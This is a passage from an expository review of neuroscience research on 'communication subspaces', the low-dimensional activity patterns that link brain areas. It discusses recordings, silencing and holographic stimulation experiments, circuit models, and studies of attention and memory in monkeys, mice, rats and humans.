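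The latent shared by all three areas appeared first in V3d, then in V2 2 milliseconds later, and in V1 4 milliseconds after that. Gokcen and colleagues describe three possible explanations: V3d passes a signal to V2, which passes it to V1; V3d feeds both areas directly; or an unrecorded area feeds all three. Recording more areas rules out some of these explanations, but the source could always be an area that wasn't recorded.

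Estimates of short delays between slow signals also depend on very small differences in correlation. The common latent had a timescale τ of 132 milliseconds. With a delay of 6 milliseconds between V3d and V1, its values in the two areas at the same instant have a correlation of exp(−36/34,848), or about 0.999, compared with 1 at the correct lag. Many time points and trials can still make the estimate precise if the model is right. But the estimated lag could be the same if V1 just responded slightly more slowly than V3d to the same input.

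Newer models relax some of these assumptions. Kong and colleagues review one method that lets the delay differ between frequencies, because a single time shift often misses such differences, and another that lets the interaction change over time. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* applies mDLAG to many brain areas during a task with sequences of licks. The model separates global latents, which contribute to every area in the model, from latents that only some areas share. A global latent could plausibly reflect brain-wide state, but a signal that one area sends to all the others would also be global.

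### Brain-wide state and the neurons that project

In awake animals, movement and arousal change activity across much of the cortex at once. If the communication subspace reflected only these changes, it should not matter whether the V1 neurons in the regression project to the target area. Researchers can test this by labelling the projecting neurons.

*Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* (Oude Lohuis et al., 2026), a poster abstract for the FENS Forum conference, reports such a comparison but gives no numbers. The researchers imaged the activity of neurons in mouse V1 and two higher visual areas, the posteromedial area (PM) and the anterolateral area. They used a virus that travels backwards along nerve fibres to label the V1 neurons that project to PM and the PM neurons that project to V1. They then compared how well the labelled neurons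 and their unlabelled neighbours predicted activity in the other areas.

In both directions, the labelled neurons accounted for more of the activity in the area they project to than the unlabelled neurons did. However, most of the variability shared across all recorded areas reflected signals related to the animal's behaviour. Removing these signals made the predictions worse overall but made the labelled neurons' advantage clearer. For example, suppose that behavioural signals let either group explain 20 per cent of PM's variance, and that the direct link adds 4 percentage points for labelled neurons and 1 for unlabelled ones. The totals, 24 and 21 per cent, are similar, but without the behavioural part they are 4 and 1 per cent.

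This is the most direct evidence so far that fibres between the areas contribute to the subspace, and that in awake mice they account for less than half of it. Oude Lohuis concludes that the shared variability only partly reflects direct communication. The V1 signals shared with PM were stronger in labelled neurons but also appeared in unlabelled ones, as one would expect if the two groups fluctuate together.

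V1 neurons that project to PM may share more of PM's other inputs, which would let them predict its activity better without driving it. The abstract also reports that these neurons correlated most strongly with the PM neurons that project back to V1. The researchers take this as consistent with a loop, which would make it hard to separate the two directions of influence from activity alone. If V1 sends PM information about the animal's movement, removing all behaviour-related activity would also remove some real communication.

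The monkeys in the V1–V2 study were anaesthetised and weren't moving, so behaviour cannot explain the subspace found there. Semedo's controls also make it unlikely that the shared fluctuations of anaesthesia explain it on their own.

### Silencing an area

Perturbing one area while recording the other directly tests whether the first affects the second. Saiki-Ishikawa, Agrios and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices*, used this method to check what recordings alone reveal about two connected areas. They studied the forelimb premotor and primary motor areas in mice trained to reach for water droplets.

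At the start of a reach, a 50-millisecond pulse of light excited the inhibitory neurons in one area, which silenced its output, while electrodes recorded the other area. Silencing either the premotor area or primary motor cortex changed activity in the other, but silencing the premotor area had the larger effect. The difference was significant over the first 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not over the first 25.

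The researchers then recorded from both areas at once without silencing either, and looked for the same asymmetry in the activity. Three measures of how well one neuron's activity predicts another's did not show it. One of them, Granger causality, tests whether a source neuron's past activity improves the prediction of a target neuron beyond what the other recorded neurons provide. It did for 69 per cent of pairs with the source in primary motor cortex and 60 per cent with the source in the premotor area, a slight difference in the direction opposite to the asymmetry. Trial-averaged activity was also almost the same in both areas. In a canonical correlation analysis, components with correlations above 0.94 captured more than 80 per cent of it, and shifting one area's activity in time by up to 30 milliseconds made hardly any difference.

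DLAG's results were closer to those of the silencing. It found shared latents in which either area led, with a median lead of 16 milliseconds for the premotor area. Its delays therefore contained information about influence that the predictions between pairs of neurons missed. However, DLAG and the silencing agree only on which area has more influence overall. This does not confirm that any single latent is a signal sent between the areas, and the researchers excluded latents whose lag did not differ significantly from zero or did not converge.

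Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues also fitted network models to the recordings, with and without silencing. In these models, the premotor area did not send more input to primary motor cortex than it received, but primary motor cortex depended more on its input because of the connections within each area. They conclude that recordings alone may not reveal an asymmetry in influence. They tested predictions between pairs of neurons, while reduced-rank regression uses whole populations, so their result doesn't automatically apply to it. But a regression on simultaneous activity has the same rank in both directions, so the number of dimensions could not reveal the asymmetry either.

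Silencing an area switches off all its activity patterns at once. This can show that the area matters to another one, but not which patterns matter, and the subspace claim requires evidence of which ones do.

### Driving one pattern at a time

Two-photon holographic stimulation can activate chosen neurons by shaping a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at a neuron that carries a light-sensitive protein. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that uses this method and covers several cortical areas of the mouse at once. In its basic form, the microscope can stimulate neurons within a square about one millimetre wide while imaging up to 5 by 5 millimetres of cortex. The researchers later enlarged the region they could stimulate about tenfold.

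In one experiment, researchers stimulated different groups of 3 to 20 neurons in the lateromedial area (LM), a visual area next to V1, then tried to identify the stimulated group from the activity of other neurons. The chance level was 0.5.

| Neurons used to identify the stimulated group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All recorded neurons, including the stimulated ones | 0.88 |
| All except the stimulated ones | 0.73 |
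| Only neurons outside LM | 0.65 |
| Only neurons outside LM, with shuffled labels in training | 0.48 |

An accuracy of 0.65 is modest, and it comes from four sessions in two mice. But common input cannot explain it, because the experimenters chose which neurons to activate. Different patterns in LM therefore do have different effects on other areas. The path of these effects is less clear, because the stimulation lasted about 600 milliseconds and the microscope took an image about every 220 milliseconds, which leaves time for signals to pass through several intermediate areas.

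The result also leaves open whether the effect is low-dimensional. If W is the matrix of true causal weights, two patterns p and q have different effects on the target whenever Wᵀ(p − q) is not zero, which can happen whether W has rank 1 or full rank. To test the subspace claim, an experimenter would also have to drive activity in the regression's private dimensions and check whether it has little effect on the target.

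The decisive experiment would start with a recording of both areas and an estimate of the communication subspace. The experimenter would then drive a source pattern inside the subspace and an equally strong one outside it, and compare the target's responses:

| What links the areas | Response to the pattern inside | Response to the pattern outside |
|---|---|---|
| A low-rank link, as estimated | The change that the fitted weights predict | Little or none |
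| Common input, or signals from target to source only | None | None |
| A link with more dimensions than the regression found | A change | Also a change |

Light that only excites neurons cannot directly produce a pattern such as (1, −1, 0), which requires neuron 2's activity to fall, but an experimenter could compare two stimulations. In the seven-neuron example, four extra spikes in neuron 1 should have the same effect on the target as four in neuron 2, since each adds 4 to y1 and to y3. The difference between the two stimulations, (4, −4, 0), is private. Four extra spikes in neuron 3 should instead add 4 to y2 and to y3 and 8 to y4. The difference between stimulating neurons 1 and 3, (4, 0, −4), is as large as the private one but changes the target's activity.

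Abdeladim and colleagues have an instrument suited to this experiment, but their decoding test compared groups of neurons with one another and did not sort them by whether they lay inside or outside an estimated subspace.

The results could also be hard to interpret. A regression gives weight to neurons that fluctuate with unrecorded projecting neurons, as in Semedo's simulation, where only 5 per cent of source neurons projected. Stimulating 20 random neurons from such a population would activate one projecting neuron on average, and none about 36 per cent of the time. The target might then fail to respond even if V1 normally sends it signals along that pattern, because the stimulation did not raise the activity of the other neurons that usually take part. Choosing from neurons labelled as projecting, as Oude Lohuis did for imaging, would reduce this problem.

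Stimulated neurons also excite and inhibit their neighbours, so a pattern that starts outside the subspace can drift into it within milliseconds. The experimenter would have to record the source area's whole response to check which pattern occurred. Strong stimulation can also push activity far beyond its natural range, where the linear fit no longer holds and a pattern outside the subspace might affect the target. Matching the stimulation to the size of natural fluctuations would make the test fairer, but the responses would be smaller, so the experiment would need many more trials.

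## What kind of circuit produces a low-dimensional subspace

Finding that V1 sends V2 signals through only a few activity patterns would not show what keeps the number small. The synapses from V1 to V2 might combine V1's neurons in only a few ways, or the signals might pass through a small group of relay neurons. The synapses might also transmit many patterns, while the activity inside one of the areas leaves only a few for a regression to detect. The regression could then measure a rank of 2 even though the wiring has a higher rank.

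### Direct synapses and relay neurons

In the seven-neuron example, the target's activity depended only on x1 + x2 and x3. Direct synapses produce this dependence if their weights have the form UVᵀ. Two relay neurons could also produce it. One would compute r1 = x1 + x2 and the other r2 = x3, and the target neurons would combine these as y1 = r1, y2 = r2, y3 = r1 + r2 and y4 = 2·r2. Both circuits implement the same map from source to target, so a regression of the target on the source can't distinguish them.

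Clark and Beiran (2025), in *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, call the relay version an anatomical bottleneck and the direct version an effective one. They suggest that loops through the thalamus, which exchanges signals with much of the cortex, could be anatomical bottlenecks between cortical areas. A link through k relay neurons has a rank of at most k. The thalamus has many neurons, so a route through it would have a low rank only if the relay neurons' activity varied in few ways. According to Thivierge and Pilzak, nearly all the fibres entering V2 come directly from V1, so the thalamic route between these areas also looks minor. But a count of fibres does not measure their influence. Silencing the relay neurons would be a better test, because it should abolish the link only if the link depends on them.

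Clark and Beiran point to Hebbian plasticity as a possible origin of low-rank direct weights. Under this rule, a synapse changes in proportion to the product of the activity of the two neurons it connects. If a source pattern n occurs together with a target pattern m, the synapse from source neuron j to target neuron i changes by an amount proportional to m_i·n_j. This adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, so ten such pairings add a matrix of rank at most ten. Any existing random weights would remain, so the total would be only approximately low-rank. Clark and Beiran accept that a realistic link may have many dimensions of steadily decreasing strength.

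Their own model assumes rank-one links between regions and works out the consequences. Each region has a very large number of neurons, N, with random connections among them plus a rank-one pattern. A neuron j in one region connects to a neuron i in another with strength m_i·n_j/N, so the whole target region receives a single number,

(1/N) Σ n_j φ_j,

where φ_j is the activity of source neuron j. If the source's activity has nothing to do with the pattern n, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is of the order of 1/√N, or about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. The chaotic activity that random connections generate therefore stays private without any gate to hold it back. Activity aligned with n passes at full strength.

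A signal can cross a region only if the pattern in which it arrives overlaps with the pattern that the next region reads. If region A drives region B along (1, 1, 0) and region C reads B along (1, −1, 0), A's signal does not reach C directly, but it would if C read B along (1, 0, 0). Clark and Beiran also find that a region passes on signals from elsewhere less well when its own activity is very strong. They show what low-rank links could do in a model, which doesn't establish that cortex has such links.

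### Changing the measured rank without changing the link

Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, simulated a sender network that drives a receiver network. They varied the activity within each network and kept the connections between the networks fixed. Each network has 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory spiking neurons on a square sheet. Neurons connect at random, with a probability that falls with distance, and the receiver does not connect back to the sender. A separate layer of independently firing neurons drives the sender, so the sender gets no shared fluctuations from outside.

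In the standard network, excitation and inhibition balance each other, and neurons fire irregularly with almost no correlation. Gozel and Doiron upset this balance in two ways. Widening the spread of the inhibitory connections from 0.1 to 0.3 of the side of the neural sheet produced patches of activity. Lengthening the decay of inhibitory currents from 8 to 24 milliseconds produced patterns that travelled across the sheet. They made each change in the sender or in the receiver. They then predicted the activity of 50 receiver neurons from that of 50 sender neurons at the same place on the sheet, using reduced-rank regression and the one-standard-error rule.

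| Change to the standard network | Receiver's firing rate (spikes per second) | Average sender–receiver correlation | Prediction accuracy compared with standard | Estimated rank compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide inhibition in the sender | 17 | 0.085 | higher | higher |
| Slow inhibition in the sender | 24 | 0.030 | higher | higher |
| Wide inhibition in the receiver | 22 | 0.006 | lower | lower |
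| Slow inhibition in the receiver | 28 | 0.005 | lower | lower |

The connections from sender to receiver followed the same rule in every network, but the estimated rank rose in some networks and fell in others. It stayed far below its maximum of 50 in all of them, even though the connections were not built from a few shared patterns. Semedo's simulation needed low-rank weights between the areas to match his recordings, but it did not model the circuits within each area.

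The rank rose and fell with prediction accuracy, as expected from a rule that drops dimensions too weak to improve the fit. Firing rates are unlikely to explain the changes. The standard receiver fired 35 spikes a second and all four altered receivers fired less, but accuracy rose in two of them, including the one that fired least.

Upsetting the balance in the sender also reduced the dimensionality of its activity, measured by the participation ratio, but raised the rank of the link. A sender can therefore appear to communicate through more dimensions when its own activity has fewer. Prediction was accurate when the two networks had similarly low dimensionality and poor when the sender had many more dimensions than the receiver. It also failed when the networks had similar dimensionality but produced different kinds of pattern.

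Gozel and Doiron then investigated why an unbalanced receiver is hard to predict. They drove a network with an input of 7 spikes a second over the upper half of the sheet and 3 over the lower half, swapped the halves, and added the two responses. In a linear network, the sum would equal the response to a uniform input of 10. The sum differed from that response by an average of 5.3 spikes a second per neuron with wide inhibition, but only 1.1 with slow inhibition. The response of a network with wide inhibition is therefore strongly nonlinear.

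They also ran the same sender spikes through the receiver twice, changing only the starting voltages of the receiver's excitatory neurons. With slow inhibition, the receiver's large-scale patterns differed between the two runs, so the receiver was generating activity of its own, which acts as noise in the regression. With wide inhibition, the large-scale patterns repeated and only the spike times of individual neurons changed, so the sender reliably controlled the receiver's large-scale activity, but a linear fit largely misses this relationship.

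The measured rank can be lower than the rank of the wiring. Suppose three target neurons, y1, y2 and y3, each copy a different source neuron with a noise variance of 1, so that the wiring has rank 3. If connections within the source make its three neurons always vary together, a regression gives rank 1. If the source neurons instead vary independently with variance 1, but the target's own circuit raises the noise variance in y2 and y3 to 99, the source explains half of y1's variance and 1 per cent of each of the others. A short recording would again give rank 1. The measured rank includes only dimensions that the wiring transmits, along which source activity varies, and whose effects can be detected above the target's own activity.

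Limits on V1's activity cannot explain why predicting V2 activity took fewer dimensions than predicting held-out V1 activity, because the same source neurons predicted both. Semedo's other checks also make a weak link, a simple target or a missed nonlinear dependence less likely as the cause, although V2's own activity could have hidden some weaker dimensions. Low-rank weights remain a reasonable explanation, but other explanations could also fit the recordings.

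### Normalisation in a model of V1 and V2

A circuit can also produce the gap between the V1–V2 link and the V1–V1 link without weights built from a few patterns. Pal and colleagues show this in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, which they released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in revised form in 2026. Their theory starts from divisive normalisation, the well-supported idea that the activity of a neuron's neighbours divides its response. If z_i is the input driving neuron i, its response is

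z_i² / (σ² + Σ z_j²),

where the sum runs over the neuron and its neighbours, and σ is a constant. With σ = 1, a neuron with a drive of 1 responds at 1/2 when it is alone. Next to a neighbour with a drive of 4, it responds at 1/18, about a ninth as much. The strongly driven neighbour hardly notices the weak neuron: its response goes from 16/17 to 16/18.

The model has 72 principal neurons in each area, arranged in a ring by the stripe orientation they prefer, and three supporting populations that adjust how strongly the principal neurons amplify one another. Each V2 neuron gets its excitation from V1 neurons with similar preferences, and V2 sends feedback to V1 through matching weights. Pal and colleagues calculate the subspace from the equations without simulating trials:

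1. Present a stimulus and run the equations without noise until the activity settles at a steady state x*.
2. Add small noise and approximate the dynamics near x* as linear, dx = J(x − x*)dt + L dW, where J describes how the circuit responds to small departures, dW is random noise and L sets where it enters.
3. Solve JC + CJᵀ = −LDLᵀ for C, the covariance matrix of the fluctuations, where D is the covariance of the noise.
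4. Choose source and target neurons and take from C the source covariance C1, the target covariance C2 and the covariance between the two groups, C3.
5. Apply reduced-rank regression to these covariances instead of to recorded activity.

This is equivalent to having unlimited data, so a lack of trials cannot hide weak dimensions. Pal and colleagues obtained the smaller count between the areas without fitting the model to the recordings.

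They trace the low count between the areas to three causes. Normalisation suppresses weakly driven neurons, so a few strongly driven ones dominate the fluctuations that the areas share. Without normalisation, the count is higher but still fairly low. The connections are local, and the count rises if every V1 neuron connects to every V2 neuron. The stimulus is a grating, which drives only neurons with similar preferences, and the count rises for noise images or natural scenes. These causes explain the low count between the areas better than they explain why it is lower than the count within V1. One plausible reason for the difference is that V1 neurons are recurrently connected to one another, while V1's fluctuations reach V2 neurons only through the connections between the areas.

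The theory predicts what should happen when the strength of each input, its gain, changes:

| What increases | How well V1 predicts V2 | How well V1 predicts other V1 neurons | V1's gamma rhythm at high contrast (roughly 40–60 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from V2 to V1 | better | worse | faster, over a broader band |
| Input to V1 | worse | worse | faster, over a narrower band |
| Input from V1 to V2 | better, but less so than with feedback | about the same | faster and weaker, over a broader band |

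Increasing feedback or input to V1 should not change the number of dimensions. In an extended model where V1 exchanges signals with V4 and V5, V1 activity better predicts activity in whichever area sends V1 stronger feedback.

Pal and colleagues also predict that, at about 10 per cent contrast, V1 activity should predict V2's fluctuations best at around 20 Hz, and that the best frequency should rise to about 40 Hz with stronger contrast. Prediction should be most accurate at around 40 per cent contrast. Coherence, a measure of how consistently two signals vary together at a given frequency, peaks at the same frequencies, partly because they calculate both quantities from the same matrix. The number of dimensions should be lowest at those frequencies, and this dip depends on normalisation.

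These predictions still need testing. The 100-millisecond spike counts from the V1–V2 study are too coarse to test the frequency predictions, because a 40 Hz fluctuation completes four cycles in each window and averages out. To vary feedback, Pal and colleagues suggest cooling or silencing a higher area. Silencing V2 completely would remove the activity that V1 is supposed to predict, so the experimenter would have to silence V2 only partly or act on another area that sends feedback to V1.

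The model's neurons have time constants of 1 millisecond, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge is too short. With 10 milliseconds, the peaks would fall to 4–6 Hz but still shift with contrast. The model also unrealistically assumes that feedback arrives without delay. The calculation assumes small noise around a steady state, which excludes the large self-generated patterns that disrupted prediction in Gozel and Doiron's networks.

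### Checking an estimate against known wiring

Nobody knows the true rank of the link between two real areas, but a modeller can set the rank in a simulation. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* recovered known ranks fairly well in simulations of two populations of ten neurons. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) ran a check on a nonlinear network with connections in both directions.

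In the modelled task, rats hear a sound with two features, its pitch and the side it comes from. The context, which changes between blocks of trials, determines which feature the rat should act on. The model has two regions, which represent the primary auditory cortex and the prefrontal cortex. A rank-one link carries the selected feature from auditory to prefrontal cortex, and another carries the context back. The regions therefore interact through two dimensions, one for each direction.

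Barbosa and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials and subtracted the average response to each condition. They kept the 10 leading principal components of each region's activity and applied canonical correlation analysis to half of the trials. In the other half, two pairs of patterns had significant correlations, which is the correct number. However, the number of correlated pairs changed with the number of components kept. Keeping too few can discard a pattern that carries signals but little variance, and keeping more creates more chances for weak correlations to appear. In a real recording, the researcher would not know that 10 was the right choice.

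The analysis also failed to separate the two directions of communication. The patterns it found lined up with the model's connections, but each mixed the feedforward signal with the feedback signal. It counted two dimensions, although the model sends only one signal from auditory cortex to prefrontal cortex and one back. The measured number of dimensions can therefore be larger than the rank of the link from source to target, as well as smaller.

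The simulation was also easier than a real experiment, since the noise was weak and every neuron was available. It tested canonical correlation analysis, not reduced-rank regression, but feedback affects both.

When Barbosa and colleagues analysed each context separately, they found two dimensions in both, but the leading dimensions of the two contexts were at right angles to each other, even though the connections were the same. The context signal from prefrontal cortex pushes some auditory neurons into the flat part of their response curve, where further input hardly changes their activity. In the model, the response is tanh(x), whose slope, 1 − tanh²(x), is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.07 at x = 2. A neuron that the context moves from 0 to 2 therefore passes on about 7 per cent as much of a small fluctuation. Different groups of neurons lose their sensitivity in the two contexts, so different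 patterns dominate the link. Each of the rat recordings came from only one of the two areas, so testing this prediction would require recording both at once.

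## Whether the subspace or the activity changes when signals are rerouted

In the model by Barbosa and colleagues, auditory and prefrontal cortex interacted through different activity patterns in the two contexts, although no connection changed. An animal that shifts its attention has a similar problem to solve. A change on the attended side of a screen should guide its next eye movement, and a change on the other side mostly should not. A communication subspace could support this rerouting in three ways:

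- **The subspace turns.** The target responds to different source patterns than before.
- **The activity moves.** The target responds to the same patterns, but the source produces more or less activity along them.
- **The gain changes.** The same activity along the same patterns has a larger or smaller effect on the target.

### What each account predicts

In a simple example, two source neurons each fluctuate with variance 1, and a target neuron is y = x1 + n, where the noise n has variance 4. The source neurons explain a fifth of y's variance, and the communication subspace is the line spanned by (1, 0). The table shows what a researcher would find after each kind of change. The last row is a drop in the target's noise, which doesn't reroute any signals. The refitted model is fitted to data from the new condition, while the old model keeps its weights from before the change.

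| What changes | New situation | Variance explained by the refitted model | Variance explained by the old model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subspace turns | y = x2 + n | 20% | −20% | 1 |
| The activity moves | x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 0 | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| The gain rises | y = 1.41·x1 + n | 33% | 30% | 1 |
| The target's noise falls | n has variance 2 | 33% | 33% | 1 |

The rank is the same in every row and three of the changes raise accuracy to 33 per cent, so neither measure alone can separate the accounts. The old model does distinguish a turned subspace from the rest, because its predictions become worse than guessing the average (hence the negative score). Telling the other rows apart requires measuring the source's variance along the subspace, the size of the weights, and the target variance that the model leaves unexplained.

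The fitted subspace can rotate between conditions without any synapse changing. Suppose y also receives input h from an unrecorded source neuron, so y = x1 + h + n. If h has a covariance of 0.5 with x2 in one condition, the regression gives weights of 1 on x1 and 0.5 on x2. If h and x2 are independent in the other condition, the weights are 1 and 0. The fitted direction rotates by 27 degrees, although only the correlation between h and x2 has changed.

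Rerouting may also act on average responses, which researchers usually subtract before analysis. In the seven-neuron example, attention might shift the source's average from (5, 3, 2) to (6, 4, 2), which raises y1 and y3 by 2 on every trial. An analysis of the fluctuations would not detect this shift.

### Attention in monkeys

*Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace* (Srinath, Ruff and Cohen, 2021) reports recordings from two monkeys that watched two small patches of moving stripes flash on and off on opposite sides of a screen. The monkeys had to look at whichever patch changed direction. A cue showed them which side to expect the change on, and it was correct 80 per cent of the time. They detected about 77 per cent of medium-difficulty changes on the cued side and 52 per cent on the other.

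The electrodes were in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the superior colliculus (SC), a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The 15 sessions had on average 20 units (single neurons or small clusters) in MT and 23 in SC. The MT and SC units responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. The cue switched sides about every hundred trials, so the monkeys sometimes attended to the patch in that part of the field and sometimes to the one on the opposite side. The researchers counted spikes from 50 to 250 milliseconds after each flash, using only flashes before the change of direction.

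They split each area's units into random halves 20 times. Each time, they used one half to predict the other half of the same area and half of the other area.

| Source and target | Dimensions, attending to the recorded neurons' patch | Dimensions, attending to the other patch | Did attention improve prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT to SC | 1.8 | 1.75 | yes |
| SC to MT | 1.6 | 1.55 | yes |
| MT to MT | 3.67 | 3.74 | no |
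| SC to SC | 4.0 | 3.9 | no |

Higher firing rates are unlikely to explain the improved prediction between areas. Attention raised firing rates in at least some sessions, and linear models tend to predict active neurons better, but this would probably have improved prediction within each area too. The improvement was also unrelated to changes in the average correlation between pairs of neurons.

A second data set had 32 sessions, each with about 51 V1 units and one MT neuron. V1 activity again predicted MT activity better when the monkey attended to a stimulus inside the MT neuron's receptive field. With one target neuron, the rank cannot exceed 1, so these sessions can't be used to tell whether the number of dimensions changed.

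Srinath and colleagues call the subspace unchanged in their title, but it was the number of dimensions that stayed the same. That count was also a coarse measure here, because each half of a population had only about ten units. When Semedo cut the V1–V2 data to 16 source neurons, his counts fell to between 1 and 1.5. A count already below 2 has little room to fall, and ten units provide little evidence for a weak extra dimension.

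Srinath and colleagues also ran a more informative test, applying the models fitted under one attention condition to data from the other. The models within each area did almost as well as before, but the models between areas lost accuracy. This loss is evidence against the idea that the same linear weights served both conditions and only the activity changed. It does not prove that the subspace rotated, because a gain change would also slightly reduce a swapped model's accuracy.

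They suggest that the subspace could be fixed but curved, so that linear methods fail to find one description for both conditions. They do not conclude from the loss that its geometry changed. If the target's response to a source pattern follows a curve, attention could shift the average activity to a steeper part, where the same fluctuation has a larger effect. They find this explanation attractive because it doesn't require synapses to change, which may take longer than a shift of attention.

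An earlier paper on the same MT and SC experiment, *Simultaneous multi-area recordings suggest that attention improves performance by reshaping stimulus representations* (Ruff and Cohen, 2019), also favours a change in the activity rather than the subspace. According to Srinath and colleagues, it found that attention reshaped the population activity in visual cortex and that premotor neurons read it out in a relatively fixed way. This fits the curved subspace, where a shift in average activity would look like a change of weights in a regression on the fluctuations.

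Two circuit models give similar results. In *Distributed and dynamical communication*, attention improved prediction between a simulated sensory area and a simulated association area, and three dimensions still gave 98 per cent of the full model's accuracy. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, stronger feedback also improved prediction between areas without adding dimensions. However, it worsened prediction within V1, whereas Srinath and colleagues found no consistent drop within either area they studied.

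### Several subspaces in one region

Shifting a region's activity from one pattern to another can change which areas its signals reach only if those areas respond to different patterns. MacDowell, Libby and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexed Subspaces Route Neural Activity Across Brain-wide Networks*, looked for such patterns in mice. They recorded spikes in eight cortical and subcortical regions while imaging calcium signals, an indirect measure of neural activity, across the cortex. Different dimensions of a region's activity correlated with activity in different sets of cortical areas, which they call subspace networks. These networks overlapped, so one region could interact with several of them at once.

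They also found that when a region's activity lined up with the dimension for a particular network, the alignment predicted how activity spread between regions. This is the most direct evidence so far for the account in which activity moves, but it is correlational. A change in the animal's state might shift both the alignment and the spread, so testing whether one causes the other would require moving the activity experimentally.

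*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that the same subspaces represent task-relevant information across several tasks, and that each task engages them flexibly. The paper defines these subspaces by what the activity represents, not by whether it predicts activity in another area. The result therefore shows that a brain can reuse fixed subspaces, but not that it uses them to route signals.

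Iyer, Siegle and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of inter-areal interactions in mouse visual cortex*, measured how much the subspaces for different partners overlap. They used Allen Institute recordings of 5,686 units in six visual areas, made in 19 sessions with awake mice on a wheel. For each target neuron, they fitted a linear model whose inputs were the activity of all the other recorded neurons and a description of the stimulus. They compared subspaces by the angles between them. In the seven-neuron example, the first target responds to the plane spanned by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second target responds to the one spanned by (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The planes share the line through (0, 0, 1), so the first angle between them is 0 degrees. The second is 90 degrees.

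The patterns linking a source area to two other areas were more alike than the patterns linking it to one other area and to its own neurons. They were still less alike than in a shuffled control, so each target had patterns partly its own. This agrees with the overlapping networks that MacDowell and colleagues found. Iyer and colleagues applied the same analysis to PredNet, an artificial network trained to predict the next video frame, and found no significant difference in similarity between pairs of patterns for two other areas and pairs that included the source area's own neurons.

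### Changes within 50 milliseconds

The Allen recordings used 120 different gratings, each flashed for 250 milliseconds about 50 times. Iyer and colleagues divided each flash into five windows of 50 milliseconds and fitted the model separately to each. Between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the grating appeared, while a wave of activity passed through the visual areas, the subspaces for different targets moved closer together, and later they moved apart again.

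When the researchers instead pooled the time windows and fitted separate models to the first and second halves of the data, the subspaces were similar, even though the blocks of stimuli were more than 30 minutes apart. The links were therefore fairly stable over half an hour but seemed to change within a quarter of a second.

The finding of rapid change is based on angles between two subspaces in the same window. If that angle changes, at least one subspace must have turned, unless the change comes from estimation error. That is a serious possibility, because estimation error makes two subspaces look further apart. Suppose the true direction is a vector of length 1 in a space of 100 neurons, and each weight has a standard error of 0.1. The error vector then has length √100 × 0.1 = 1, the same as the true direction, and two separate estimates of that direction lie about 60 degrees apart. If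 a burst of spikes halves the standard error, the angle falls to about 37 degrees, with no change in the link between the areas. Neurons fire most during the wave of activity after a flash, so estimation error could fall then.

The fits were also weak. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.16 in 10-millisecond bins, which corresponds to explaining less than 3 per cent of the variance.

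Iyer and colleagues note that shuffled data gave almost the same first angle as the real data, probably because both were lined up with the onset of the grating. The leading pattern may therefore reflect activity that the onset triggers in every area, which would also bring the subspaces together in the same 50 to 150 milliseconds.

I would not dismiss the result entirely, since the patterns that V1 and V2 shared in anaesthetised monkeys also changed between the start of the grating and the blank screen, as signalling shifted from feedforward to feedback. A fitted subspace that mixes feedforward and feedback signals will rotate whenever the mixture changes, and synapses are unlikely to change and change back within 50 milliseconds.

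### A maze, a go signal and a passive replay

Most evidence on the rerouting that matters for behaviour comes from attention tasks. Young, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied memory instead, in *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns*. Seven rats learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped track within a single day, while electrodes recorded from the prefrontal cortex and CA1, a part of the hippocampus.

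The researchers counted spikes in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in 50-millisecond bins and applied canonical correlation analysis to the counts. If U is the activity along a hippocampal pattern and V the activity along the prefrontal pattern paired with it, (U + V)/√2 and (U − V)/√2 measure the shared and unshared parts of the activity. For example, if U and V are both 3, the shared part is about 4.2 and the unshared part is 0. The researchers used these measures to predict the rat's speed, position, running direction and whether its choice was correct. Shared activity predicted behaviour well, but activity local to one region did not.

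They also fitted reduced-rank regression separately in periods of strong and weak brain rhythms. Both the rhythms and the rat's speed changed the subspace's structure and how well it predicted activity. The study's preprint, *Hippocampal-prefrontal communication subspaces align with behavioral and network patterns*, reports that theta coherence, or how well theta waves (6–12 cycles a second) in the two regions keep in step, was not the better predictor. This was unexpected, because the theory of communication through coherence suggests that shared activity depends on this coherence. The published version instead emphasises the strength of the theta rhythm.

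When a rat runs freely, no stimulus repeats, so there is no average response to subtract. If hippocampal and prefrontal neurons both respond to where the rat is and how fast it runs, their shared activity patterns will follow its behaviour even if the regions exchange no signals. A change in the subspace with speed could then mean that the rat's movement affects the two regions differently at different speeds. The researchers also tested their behavioural predictions on randomly chosen bins, many right next to training bins, which probably inflates the measured accuracy.

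*A Communication Subspace Relays Behaviorally-relevant Information from Human Prefrontal to Motor Cortex* (Binish, Knight and Helfrich, 2025), a conference abstract, extends the idea to people. Twelve patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain, responded faster to predictable targets than to random ones. Analyses of single signals from prefrontal and motor cortex did not explain the difference, but the researchers found a low-dimensional subspace between the areas, and prefrontal activity along it correlated with behaviour (ρ = 0.79, p = 0.0037).

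A correlation of that size with that p-value implies about 11 data points, so it probably compares patients with one another. With 11 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Such a correlation can show that people with more activity along the subspace behaved differently, but not that each person moved activity into the subspace when the context required it. Each electrode also sums the activity of many neurons, so the axes of this activity space are electrodes rather than neurons, and the recordings may miss a pattern that is private among neurons.

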